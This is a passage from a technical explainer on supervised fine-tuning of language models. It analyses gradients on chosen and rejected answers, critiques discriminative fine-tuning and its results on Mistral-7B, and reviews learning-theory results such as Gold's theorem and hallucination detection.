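In the curves that Ren and Sutherland plot, the target rises throughout while the rejected answer rises only a little and then falls, so the gap between them widens. The gradients explain why this is the usual outcome on a training prompt. Write $g_+$ for the gradient of the target's log-probability and $g_-$ for that of the rejected answer. One small step on the target raises the target's log-probability by $\eta \lVert g_+ \rVert^2$ and changes the rejected answer's by $\eta \, g_+ \cdot g_-$. The gap therefore changes by

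$$\eta \left( \lVert g_+ \rVert^2 - g_+ \cdot g_- \right)$$

The rejected answer becomes more likely whenever the dot product is positive, but the gap narrows only if the dot product exceeds $\lVert g_+ \rVert^2$. If $g_+$ has length 2, the rejected answer's gradient has length 3, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, then the dot product is 3 and $\lVert g_+ \rVert^2$ is 4, so both answers become more likely and the gap widens. With a cosine of 0.8, the dot product is 4.8 and the gap narrows. The gap can narrow only if the rejected answer has the longer gradient, as it might if the model already fits the target well and the rejected answer badly.

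On a prompt outside the training set, no squared term favours the good answer. The gap there changes by $\eta$ times the difference between two dot products, and the sign of that change depends on whether the trained answer has more in common with the good answer or the bad one. In the software versions example, it had more in common with the bad one.

This may explain why the two experiments look different. Hong and colleagues describe the chosen and rejected answers as comparably likely during training. They measured each batch as training reached it, and their other SFT runs made only one pass over the data. If the pilot also made only one pass, the model had not yet trained on the answers in each new batch. Ren and Sutherland returned to the same 500 prompts over several passes, so part of their widening gap must come from the model memorising the target answers. The upward pull was generally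 weaker on test-set prompts. A widening gap on training prompts is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned to tell good answers from bad ones.

Ren says the experiments supporting this approach are limited to medium-sized datasets and models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Much larger models might separate right from wrong answers more sharply because they can represent finer differences between prompts, but these experiments cannot show whether they do.

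In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose right answers over wrong ones after fine-tuning. They trained models from the Qwen, LLaMA and OLMo2 families until the loss levelled off, then turned each training example into a multiple-choice question, with the target answer as the correct option and plausible but wrong alternatives. For example, one wrong option for the prompt "Explain what deep learning is" described it as a rule-based system. They counted an example as unlearned if the model chose the correct option in fewer than a fifth of its attempts, meaning none out of five. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of the examples remained unlearned.

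A model guessing at random among four options would get about 24% of questions wrong all five times. But Xue and colleagues found that largely the same examples failed with different random seeds, which would not happen if the models were guessing. Some failures might still come from the change of format, because the models were trained to write answers but were tested on picking one.

The result shows that a model with a low training loss can still prefer wrong answers, even on its training data. It does not show that SFT created this preference. Xue and colleagues identify causes that include missing knowledge, conflicts with what the model learned in pretraining, contradictory examples and forgetting. To attribute the preference to the indirect pull from other answers, they would have needed to find examples that the model got right before SFT and wrong afterwards, then trace the change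 to similar training examples.

### Which measurement would show a failure

The log-probability of one exact answer is a poor guide to what users will see. In one of Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the average log-probability of the target answers rose from −130 to −90. Even −90 corresponds to a probability of only about $8 \times 10^{-40}$, so these numbers matter only to the extent that they represent many similar answers.

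Accuracy depends on the total probability of all wrong answers, but what a rise in that total means depends on the starting model. Suppose a base model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and wrongly 10% of the time, and otherwise continues the text without answering. After SFT, it answers correctly 70% of the time and wrongly 30%. Wrong answers have tripled, but their share of all answers has fallen from 50% to 30%. If a model already answers every question, any increase in wrong answers must reduce correct ones, so a rise in wrong answers from 20% to 30% means that correct answers fall from 80% to 70%.

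For dangerous requests, the absolute rate of harmful answers matters even when the ratio of refusals to harmful answers improves. Suppose SFT raised refusals from 1% to 80% and usable instructions for a weapon from 2% to 10%. Refusals would go from half as common as the instructions to eight times as common, but the model would give out the instructions five times as often as before.

A direct test would be to sample a model's answers to prompts outside the training set, both before and after SFT, and count the wrong ones however they are worded. The comparison should start from a model that already answers questions, such as a checkpoint from early in the run, so that learning the format doesn't affect the result. If the share of wrong answers then rises, training on good answers has made the model worse on those prompts.

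Comparing the log-probabilities of a right and a wrong answer could help locate the cause if the two differed only in the error, as "It is Canberra" and "It is Sydney" do. The same person or model should write both, since an answer can become more likely just because its style matches the training answers. If training on other prompts raised the wrong answer's probability relative to the right one's, format could not explain the change. The rejected answers in the existing experiments do not meet this standard. Ren and Sutherland describe theirs as less preferred "but still reasonable", so a rise in their probability may not mean that errors became more likely.

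## The argument that the objective should be discriminative

Guo and colleagues argue that SFT can leave a model likely to give wrong answers because SFT uses the wrong kind of objective. Their method, discriminative fine-tuning, replaces the cross-entropy loss on the target answer with a loss that compares the target with every other possible answer. The method uses the same prompts and target answers as SFT, without preference labels or a reward model (a separate model that scores answers).

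At the setting that worked best in their main experiments, the exact form of this objective is identical to SFT. The algorithm they ran differs from SFT because of how the software samples and weights negative answers, and it scored slightly better on average.

### The comparison with image classifiers

The argument runs as follows:

1. Fine-tuning should make good answers more likely than bad ones.
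2. SFT raises the probability of the good answers but does not guarantee that the bad ones become unlikely.
3. An image classifier also trains only on correct labels, yet nobody has to add a stage that marks "dog" as better than "cat" for a picture of a dog.
4. The classifier can do without that stage because its training is discriminative, meaning that it pushes the score of the correct label above the scores of the others. Fine-tuning should do the same for answers.

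This complaint about SFT is common. A survey, *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), states that SFT can use only positive data, while preference optimisation can also use negative data. Ren writes that SFT teaches the model "what to do" and that many preference methods also teach it "what not to do". Both accurately describe the data each method uses. Guo and colleagues go further and blame the form of the loss, mainly because of a comparison with classifiers.

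Image classifiers usually minimise the same loss as SFT. A classifier computes one logit for each label, applies softmax and takes the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. For a picture of a dog, the loss has no separate term for "cat", but a gradient step still lowers the logit of "cat" in proportion to its probability. SFT does the same at every position in an answer, with tokens as the labels, so its loss is no more one-sided than a classifier's.

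On the earlier question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, SFT closely resembles training a classifier. The right and wrong answers differ only in the last token, so training on the right answer directly lowers the probability of the wrong one. The wrong token can still be likely after one training step, but the same is true of a wrong label when training a classifier.

SFT is already discriminative in the usual textbook sense. A discriminative model learns the probability of an output given an input, while a generative model also learns the distribution of the inputs. In SFT, the model learns the probability of an answer given a prompt, normally with no loss on the prompt. Guo and colleagues use "discriminative" more narrowly, to mean directly comparing whole answers.

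Classifiers and language models differ in their outputs. An image classifier with 1,000 labels lowers the logits of all 999 wrong labels at every training step. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{100}$ possible answers of 20 tokens, and a training step on one target answer directly lowers the logits of wrong tokens only at the positions along that answer. A classifier also makes only one decision per image, so it never has to continue from its own mistake.

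A correct label also carries more information than a target answer. If every picture shows one animal, the label "dog" implies that all the other labels are wrong, so preference labels would add nothing for the classifier. However, pairing "Suggest a name for my dog" with "Rex" doesn't indicate whether "Bella" is also a good answer. Changing the objective cannot add this missing information, but preference labels can, by marking which of two answers is worse.

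An image generator is a closer comparison to a language model, because it also has to produce one of a vast number of possible outputs. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (Zheng et al., 2025) reports that a discriminative objective improved image generators that had originally learned by maximising likelihood. This weakens the contrast between images and text, since image generators can also benefit from discriminative training in addition to likelihood training.

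### The likelihood of an answer among all answers

Guo and colleagues start from a score $s(y, x)$ that measures how well the answer $y$ fits the prompt $x$. They then apply softmax to the scores of all possible texts, a set written $\mathcal{Y}$, and call the result the discriminative likelihood:

$$P_d(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(y,x)/\tau}}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} e^{s(y',x)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in score affect the result. If one answer scores 1 point more than another, its discriminative likelihood is 2.7 times as high at $\tau = 1$ and 7.4 times as high at $\tau = 0.5$. Training minimises $-\tau \log P_d$ for the target answer, which equals

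$$-s(y, x) + \tau \log \sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} e^{s(y',x)/\tau}$$

The loss falls when the target's score rises or when the scores of other answers fall.

Guo and colleagues call this a "paradigm shift" from predicting tokens to predicting data. The idea of scoring whole texts is older. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes globally normalised models, which give every complete text a score and divide that score by the total for all texts, as the discriminative likelihood does. According to *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024), language models of this type go back to work by Rosenfeld and colleagues in 2001.

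Those models can use a score that has nothing to do with next-token probabilities. Guo and colleagues need a model that can still write text, so they use the logarithm of the ordinary generative likelihood, $s(y,x) = \log P(y \mid x)$. They expect a good model to give a higher probability to an answer that fits the prompt better. With this score, the loss becomes

$$-\log P(y \mid x) + \tau \log \sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} P(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau}$$

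The first term is the SFT loss. Guo and colleagues present the second as a penalty on possibly bad answers.

### At a temperature of 1, the exact objective is SFT

The penalty vanishes at $\tau = 1$. Guo and colleagues do not give this derivation, but it takes one line:

$$\log \sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} P(y' \mid x) = \log 1 = 0$$

The sum is 1 because it includes the probability of every answer the model could give. A language model normalises its probabilities at each position, and *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) notes that this also normalises the distribution over whole sequences. This requires every answer to end eventually, which a limit on length guarantees. Lowering the probability of one answer therefore raises the total probability of the others by the same amount.

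The gradient gives the same result. For a globally normalised model, *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning* (2019) gives a standard formula that, at $\tau = 1$, reads

$$\nabla \log P_d(y \mid x) = \nabla s(y, x) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim P_d}\left[\nabla s(y', x)\right]$$

The second part lowers the scores of answers drawn from the model, each in proportion to its probability. When the score is the log-probability, these changes cancel. Suppose there are only three possible answers, each with its own logit, and their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Lowering the first answer's score lowers its logit by 0.25. Lowering the second answer's score raises the first answer's logit by 0.15, and lowering the third's raises it by 0.10, so the net change is zero. The same happens for the other two logits.

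Guo and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 for the variant of discriminative fine-tuning that uses the plain log-probability. They chose 1.0 for both their mathematics and general-purpose experiments. If the software had computed the sum exactly, those runs would have been standard SFT.

### What other temperatures do

At other temperatures the extra term measures how widely the model spreads its probability. The Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$, a family of measures of spread, is

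$$H_\alpha(P) = \frac{1}{1 - \alpha} \log \sum_{y} P(y)^\alpha$$

Setting $\alpha = 1/\tau$ and rearranging gives

$$\tau \log \sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau} = -(1 - \tau)\, H_{1/\tau}(P)$$

For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at $\tau = 0.5$, the squares sum to 0.38, so the left side is half the logarithm of 0.38, or −0.484. The Rényi entropy of order 2 is 0.968, so the right side is −0.5 × 0.968, also −0.484.

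Below a temperature of 1, the loss therefore rewards the model for spreading its probability more widely. For a one-token answer, the loss has the same gradient as GEM, the method for preserving variety described earlier. The term depends on each answer's probability but not on whether the answer is right.

The best possible model under this loss follows from a standard fact, which *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) restates: maximising likelihood minimises the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model. Here the fitted distribution is $P_d$, which is proportional to $P^{1/\tau}$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, $P_d$ matches the data distribution $P^*$, so the probabilities with which the model writes its answers satisfy

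$$P(y \mid x) \propto P^*(y \mid x)^\tau$$

If three answers make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, the optimum at different temperatures is as follows.

| Temperature | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.415 | 0.322 | 0.263 |
| 1 (same as the data) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |

A temperature below 1 amplifies rare mistakes in the data. Suppose 99% of the target answers to a question give the right date and 1% give a wrong one. At a temperature of 0.8, the optimal model gives the wrong date 2.5% of the time, and at 0.5, about 9%. A temperature of 2 would cut the error rate to 0.01%, but it would also cut a correct answer that made up 1% of the data by the same amount. At any of these temperatures, the optimal model gives zero probability to an answer that never occurs in the data, as it does under SFT.

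With one recorded answer per prompt, the optimum on the training prompts gives that answer all the probability at every temperature. Temperature can still affect how training reaches that optimum and how the model generalises, but it adds no information about which other answers are wrong.

### How the algorithm estimates the sum

No software can add up the probabilities of every possible text, so the algorithm estimates the sum from samples. In the general-purpose experiment it works like this:

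1. Before training, the base model writes a pool of answers to each prompt. The software adds the instruction "You are an unhelpful assistant." and samples at a temperature of 0.7, choosing from the 50 most likely tokens at each position and stopping after 320 tokens. This sampling temperature is separate from $\tau$.
2. Whenever training reaches a prompt, the software draws $B$ answers from its pool, without reusing any, and treats them as negative. With $B = 2$ and two passes over the data, each prompt needs four.
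3. The software gives each negative answer $y'$ a weight, $w = P(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau} / P_0(y' \mid \bar{x})$. Here $P_0$ is the base model's probability and $\bar{x}$ is the prompt with the added instruction.
4. It averages the weights to get $\bar{w}$ and updates a running estimate $u$ of the sum for that prompt, which starts at 1: $u_{\text{new}} = (1 - \gamma)\, u_{\text{old}} + \gamma\, \bar{w}$.
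5. The training step raises the target's log-probability with a strength of 1 and lowers that of each negative answer with a strength of $w / (B\, u_{\text{new}})$.

Dividing by $P_0$ corrects for the choice of sampler, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three answers, while the sampler produces them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. At $\tau = 1$ the weights are 2.5, 1 and 0.4, and their average under the sampler is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1, which is the correct sum. Any sampler that can produce every answer gives the same average, so with perfect weights and enough samples, it would not matter whether the base model tended to give helpful or unhelpful answers.

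The gradient of a logarithm requires dividing by the sum, and dividing by a noisy estimate of the sum gives a biased result. If the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, its average is 1, but the average of its reciprocal is 1.33. The running estimate reduces this bias by averaging over visits to the same prompt, which makes the estimate less noisy.

### How the algorithm departs from SFT

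At $\tau = 1$ the pushes on the negative answers should cancel, as they do in the exact gradient, but several features of the published algorithm prevent this.

The software doesn't sample answers from the distribution that the published formula assumes. It draws them at a temperature of 0.7 from a shortened list of tokens, which favours the base model's typical answers. If it then divides by the base model's ordinary probability, as the formula specifies, it only partly corrects for how often each answer is drawn. At that temperature, one-token answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would appear at rates of about 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15. The most likely answer would appear too often, and training would lower its probability whether it was right or wrong.

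Two samples are also far too few for the weights to average out, because small changes at each token can greatly change the probability of a long answer. If training lowers the log-probability of a 200-token answer by 0.05 per token, the answer's weight falls by a factor of about 22,000. Most weights will then be close to zero, and the rest of the sum must come from a few rare answers that two samples will probably miss.

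The running estimate has the clearest effect. A prompt comes up once per pass, so in the general-purpose experiment each estimate gets only two updates, and its starting value of 1 still matters. At $\tau = 1$, this starting value is exactly correct. The next table gives the total downward push on the negative answers at the first visit, where the upward push on the target is 1. The values follow from the update rule with $\gamma = 0.85$, which Guo and colleagues chose.

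| Average weight of the negative answers | Push with $\gamma = 1$ | Push with $\gamma = 0.85$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

With $\gamma = 1$, the software discards the starting value and divides the weights by their own average, so the total push is always 1. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of the negative answers at full strength, even after they have become extremely unlikely. With $\gamma = 0.85$, the push weakens as their weights fall.

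The algorithm therefore applies negative updates, which lower the probability of particular answers. Guo and colleagues' training curves are consistent with this. The log-likelihood of the target answers changes much as it does under SFT, while the log-likelihood of the sampled negatives falls, which they take as a sign that the model is learning to distinguish the two. The exact objective at $\tau = 1$ would have given the same curves as SFT.

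### The length-normalised variant

A second variant of discriminative fine-tuning differs from SFT even in theory. It scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, $s(y,x) = \frac{1}{|y|} \log P(y \mid x)$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. At $\tau = 1$, exponentiating this score gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For the earlier answers "It is Canberra" and "It is Sydney", with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.24, the geometric means are 0.49 and 0.62. These two alone add up to 1.11, so the sum over all answers is no longer fixed at 1, and training can change it.

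However, the exact sum would be a poor guide to bad answers because nonsense would dominate it. Suppose a plausible answer scores −1 per token and random text scores −15. At $\tau = 0.3$, the plausible answer adds 0.036 to the sum and each random text adds about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ texts of ten tokens, nearly all of them nonsense, which would together add about $2 \times 10^{28}$. With no limit on length, the sum would be infinite.

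Guo and colleagues replace the full sum with one over the answers sampled from the base model. They justify this partly with a chart in which sampled answers score much higher than random text. The chart supports the claim about individual answers, but it doesn't account for how many random texts there are. The approximation is easier to defend as an objective in its own right. With $m$ sampled answers $y'_1, \dots, y'_m$, the loss is

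$$\tau \log \left( \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{(s(y'_j, x) - s(y, x))/\tau} \right)$$

This objective compares the target with a few sampled answers and ignores all other text. It puts the most weight on the negative answers that are most likely under the model. At $\tau = 0.3$, the temperature that Guo and colleagues chose for general-purpose training, two negative answers that score −0.5 and −1.0 receive 84% and 16% of the downward push.

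They write that preference optimisation, which averages a separate loss over each pair, lacks this property. This overstates the difference, because the logistic loss in DPO, a common preference method, also pushes a negative answer down harder as its score rises relative to the target's. The length-normalised variant, however, divides the push among the negative answers, so one very likely mistake can receive nearly all of it.

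The loss over sampled answers has no lower limit because it leaves the target out of the sum. It can keep falling as the sampled answers become less likely, even if the target becomes no more likely. The exact discriminative loss cannot fall below zero, because the likelihood cannot exceed 1.

### Results on Mistral-7B

Guo and colleagues ran their main tests on Mistral-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. For mathematics, they trained it on MetaMathQA, a collection of 395,000 worked problems, and compared it with MetaMath-Mistral-7B, an existing SFT model. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, their main variant solved 79.15% and the SFT model solved 77.7%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the main variant solved 28.34% and the SFT model solved 28.2%. The length-normalised variant solved 78.77% of GSM8K and 28.62% of MATH.

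These differences are small. The main variant solved about 19 more of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems than the SFT model did, and about seven more of the 5,000 in MATH. Each GSM8K score has a standard error of about 1.1 points from the sampling of test problems.

In the general-purpose experiment, they trained the same base model on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback and averaged its scores on seven benchmarks. They also tried several preference methods with the same base-model samples as rejected answers. In other runs, they applied preference methods after SFT, using UltraFeedback's own rejected answers.

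| Training | Source of negative answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 61.79 |
| Discriminative fine-tuning, main variant | Base model | 62.84 |
| Discriminative fine-tuning, length-normalised | Base model | 62.56 |
| ORPO | Base model | 61.97 |
| SimPO combined with SFT | Base model | 60.13 |
| KTO | Base model | 59.53 |
| SPIN | Base model | 57.80 |
| SimPO | Base model | 51.40 |
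| SFT, then KTO | UltraFeedback | 63.04 |
| SFT, then DPO | UltraFeedback | 62.98 |
| SFT, then SimPO | UltraFeedback | 62.06 |

The main variant beat SFT by about one point. Nearly 90% of that gain came from three of the seven benchmarks: GSM8K, where the score rose from 45.26 to 48.22; TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions; and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score fell by half a point. The paper reports one score per setting and does not report variation between repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of a one-point difference would remain if the experiment were repeated.

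In five of the benchmarks, the model chooses among given options. These benchmarks measure whether it ranks the right option highest, which is useful evidence on this question, but they don't measure how often it writes a wrong answer. Only GSM8K and IFEval score text that the model writes.

Guo and colleagues conclude that preference methods cannot improve on SFT when their negative answers come from the base model. ORPO was a slight exception, averaging 61.97 against 61.79 for SFT, and its IFEval score of 53.41 was higher than that of either variant of discriminative fine-tuning. The other preference methods did badly, and SimPO solved only 2.58% of GSM8K. Most of these methods normally start from a model that has already had SFT, but here they started from the base model. When they were applied after SFT with the same base-model samples, they still did worse than SFT alone, with DPO averaging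 58.57 and SimPO 56.98.

How discriminative fine-tuning compares with preference optimisation on labelled pairs depends heavily on the data used in the earlier SFT stage. A common pipeline, SFT on UltraChat followed by DPO on UltraFeedback, averaged 57.67, well below plain SFT on UltraFeedback. Guo and colleagues therefore built a stronger baseline that used UltraFeedback for both stages. It scored 62.98, which is 0.14 points above discriminative fine-tuning. On these benchmarks, discriminative fine-tuning roughly matched preference optimisation without anyone labelling the rejected answers.

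Discriminative fine-tuning did less well on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the quality of written answers. It beat SFT and the preference methods that used base-model samples, and came close to some that used labelled pairs, such as KTO, but it scored below DPO and SimPO. Guo and colleagues point out that its answers were shorter and that the judge tends to favour long ones. Length can't be the whole explanation, because they report a length-adjusted version of the score.

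The method also outperformed SFT on two other models, averaging 41.07 against SFT's 40.63 on Qwen-2.5-0.5B and 69.44 against 67.56 on Llama3-8B-Instruct. The Llama model had already been trained to follow instructions, and the comparison omits its scores before the new fine-tuning. Some of its larger gain could therefore come from the method damaging the model less than SFT did, rather than teaching it more.

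Discriminative fine-tuning saves labelling but not computation. On four A100 GPUs, the main variant took 9.21 hours and the length-normalised one 7.27, compared with 7.34 for SFT followed by DPO. Generating the negative answers took another 1.33 hours.

### Which part of the method helps

Guo and colleagues varied the sampling and the running estimate separately, which gives some evidence about the source of the gain. The running estimate matters most. With $\gamma$ between 0.80 and 0.95, the average score stayed between 62.52 and 62.84. With $\gamma = 1$, it fell to 52.45, and the GSM8K score more than halved, to 22.14. They attribute the drop to a less accurate estimate of the sum. Based on the update rule, a more specific cause may be that the push on the negative answers never fades when $\gamma = 1$.

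Asking the base model for bad answers made less difference. The average was 62.84 when it was told to be unhelpful, 62.35 when it was told to answer truthfully, 62.44 with a chat format and no instruction, and 62.34 with the bare prompt. All four beat SFT, and more than half of the gain over SFT remained when the model was told to answer truthfully. A base model's attempts at good answers may still be worse than UltraFeedback's preferred ones, so they can be useful negatives. But the method does not seem to need answers that anyone has identified as wrong.

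At a sampling temperature of 0, the base model gives the same answer every time, and repeated copies of one answer cannot estimate a sum over all possible answers. The average was still 62.15, or 0.36 points above SFT. This gain could be noise, but if it is real, it must come from lowering the probability of that answer. At temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, the averages were 62.37, 62.84 and 62.69.

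More negative answers per prompt ($B$) should also give a better estimate of the sum. The average rose from 62.33 to 62.84 when $B$ went from one to two, but fell to 62.47 with four. Guo and colleagues suspect overfitting. Another possible explanation is that a better estimate would bring the method closer to SFT at $\tau = 1$, but the differences are too small to favour either explanation.

Setting $\gamma = 0$ would fix the estimate at its exact value of 1. If the negative answers were also drawn from the model as it trains, at full temperature and with correct weights, the method would reproduce SFT apart from random noise. Restoring the original sampling and estimation one at a time would then show which departures from the exact objective produce the gain.

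Tianbao Yang, one of Guo's co-authors, also contributed to *DisCO*, by Li, Lin and colleagues. *DisCO* applies the discriminative idea to reinforcement learning with rewards that take only two values, such as right and wrong. It connects the GRPO algorithm with discriminative methods in supervised learning and builds a new training method on that connection. The reward labels answers as good or bad, which the temperature and the sum over all answers cannot do.

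## What can and cannot be learned from correct examples alone

Since the 1960s, mathematicians have studied what a learner can work out from correct examples alone. Recent papers apply the resulting theorems to language models and argue that feedback on wrong answers is crucial or even necessary. The theorems show that some questions can't be settled by any number of correct examples, but their assumptions only partly fit fine-tuning.

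### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold published the basic model in 1967. A language in this model is a set of strings, and the learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the target. The learner receives the target's strings one at a time, in any order, and every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner names a candidate. It identifies the target in the limit if, from some point on, it always gives the same correct answer. The learner sees no strings outside the target and gets no feedback on its guesses.

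Gold wanted to model how children learn to speak. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) calls the claim that infants learn grammar only from correct sentences "now-contentious". De Marcken's thesis, *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* (1996), reviewed the debate and found little evidence that children rely on corrections. It also noted that in some cultures people do not speak to infants who cannot yet talk.

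A family of languages made up of whole numbers instead of strings shows the difficulty. The candidate $L_n$ contains every whole number from $-n$ upwards, so $L_3$ contains −3, −2, −1, 0, 1 and so on. Another candidate, $L_\infty$, contains all whole numbers.

Suppose the target is $L_3$ and the learner guesses $L_1$. This guess is too small, and the example −3 will refute it because −3 is in $L_3$ but not in $L_1$. If the learner guesses $L_\infty$ instead, every number it sees will also belong to its guess. As de Marcken writes, a learner whose guess is a superset of the target "will never receive correcting evidence".

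A cautious learner could always guess the smallest candidate that fits the examples so far. This works for every $L_n$, but if the target is $L_\infty$, the guess keeps changing forever. No cleverer strategy avoids the problem. Take any learner that succeeds on every $L_n$, and choose its examples as follows:

1. Show it 0, 1, 2 and so on. These could be the start of a complete list of $L_0$, so at some point the learner must name $L_0$.
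2. Show it −1, then continue counting upwards from where the list stopped. The examples now fit $L_1$, so the learner must eventually name $L_1$.
3. Do the same with −2, −3 and every further negative number.

Every whole number eventually appears in this list, which makes the list a valid presentation of $L_\infty$. But the learner changes its answer infinitely often, so it fails to identify $L_\infty$.

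Gold proved that the same failure affects any family that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition for a family to be identifiable. Each candidate must have a tell-tale, a finite set of its strings that is not fully contained in any smaller candidate inside it. For $L_3$, the number −3 is enough. $L_\infty$ has no tell-tale, because any finite set of whole numbers also fits inside some $L_n$. The family would be identifiable without $L_\infty$.

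The difficulty goes away if the learner eventually sees every whole number, labeled as inside or outside the target. The learner can then name the first candidate on its list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate disagrees with the target about some number, and the label on that number eliminates that candidate. If the target is $L_3$, the label "−4 is outside" eliminates $L_\infty$, $L_4$ and everything larger. This works for every countable family, which is one whose members can be put in a numbered list.

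A wrong string may be of little use if nothing marks it as wrong. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of strings in which exactly one belongs to the target, with no label showing which. If the target is either the even numbers or the odd numbers, one correct example identifies it, but the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6) fit both. Such pairs can still help when the data contain mistakes. Suppose the target is every whole number except one. A list of examples that may contain one mistake can include every number, and then it doesn't show which number is excluded. Every correct pair, however, contains the excluded number. Preference data carry more information than these pairs because they mark which answer is better.

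### Writing correct answers without finding the boundary

A language model only has to write correct answers, which can be much easier than identifying the set of all correct answers. The results for four goals are as follows.

| Goal | Correct examples only | Every string labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the target | Possible for some families | Always possible |
| Generate new correct strings | Always possible | Always possible |
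| Generate all unseen correct strings and nothing else | Impossible for most families | Always possible |
| Detect whether a model gives false outputs | Possible for the same families as identification | Always possible |

"Always" means for every countable family, in the limit, and the results on generation also require infinite languages.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved the result on generating new correct strings in 2024. In the family of whole numbers, the learner can output the next positive number it has not seen. That number is correct for every candidate, although the learner may never find out which one is the target. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that identifying a language requires its complete boundary, while generating from it requires only some infinite safe part. Gold's theorem therefore does not imply that a model trained on correct answers must write wrong ones.

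The safe strategy can miss correct answers. A learner that outputs only positive numbers never outputs −3, even when −3 is correct. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove that for most families, no generator in a large class, which includes models that predict the next token, has both consistency and breadth. A generator is consistent if the chance that it can output anything false, or anything from its training data, goes to zero as the data grow. It has breadth if the chance that it can output every unseen correct string goes to one.

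If a generator could produce all the unseen correct strings and nothing else, and software could check whether it could produce a given string, a learner could use the generator to identify the target. With labelled negative examples, the learner can identify the target without such a generator, so a generator can have both consistency and breadth.

This result concerns which strings a model can output at all, not how often it outputs them. A model that uses softmax gives every string some probability, so it always has breadth and is never consistent. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) likewise notes that such a model will hallucinate with positive probability. Even an error rate of one in a trillion would count as a failure under this definition, though no user would notice it. The trade-off becomes more relevant when software samples only from the most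 likely tokens, because this rules out some strings entirely, but the theorem still gives no error rate.

### Detecting false outputs

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that catching a model's false statements with a detector trained only on true ones is as hard as identifying the language. Here the language $K$ is the set of true statements, and $G$ is the set of statements the model can output. The model hallucinates if $G$ contains anything outside $K$. At each step, the detector receives another true statement, checks whether particular statements belong to $G$, and gives a verdict on whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if, for every $K$, $G$ and order of examples, its verdicts are eventually always correct.

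One direction of the proof shows how to build a detector from a learner that can identify $K$. The detector runs the learner and searches all possible statements for one that belongs to $G$ but not to the learner's current guess. Once the guess is right, the detector eventually finds a false output if there is one.

Conversely, suppose a working detector exists. A learner can use it to identify $K$ by treating each candidate language as if it were the output of a model. The learner rejects a candidate when the examples include a true statement that the candidate lacks, or when the detector flags the candidate for including a false statement. The learner then names the first remaining candidate, which after enough examples must be $K$.

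In the example with whole numbers, a model that can output any whole number hallucinates if the target is $L_3$ but not if it is $L_\infty$. The examples never rule out $L_\infty$, so no detector can be right in the limit about every candidate.

With labels, a detector checks whether the model can output any of the statements labelled false so far, which does not require identifying $K$. It will eventually find such a statement if the model hallucinates, and will never find one otherwise.

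The second proof depends on labels that eventually cover every false statement. A preference dataset covers only a tiny fraction of them, and this detector would miss any error not on its list. A verdict that the model does not hallucinate is never final, because the next label might overturn it. Karbasi and colleagues say their results support training with human feedback. The theorems show that negative labels can add information that correct examples lack, but they don't show that a realistic number of labels is enough. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many are needed.

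They also mistakenly claim, in their introductory example, that no detector works for the family consisting of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The number $i$ is a tell-tale for the multiples of $i$, and a learner can identify the target by taking the greatest common divisor of the examples. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, but it makes the problem look harder than it is. Correct examples are enough for some infinite families in which some sets contain others.

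### From writing valid answers to recognising them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive an actual error rate. They compare a model's rate of wrong answers with its performance on a classification test that asks, "Is this answer valid?" For each prompt $c$, there is a set $V_c$ of valid answers and a set $E_c$ of plausible errors. Half the test items are valid answers from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The language model itself serves as the classifier, accepting an answer if its probability is above $1/\min_c |E_c|$. Then

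$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an erroneous answer, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the test. The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers it accepts and those answers' share of the training distribution.

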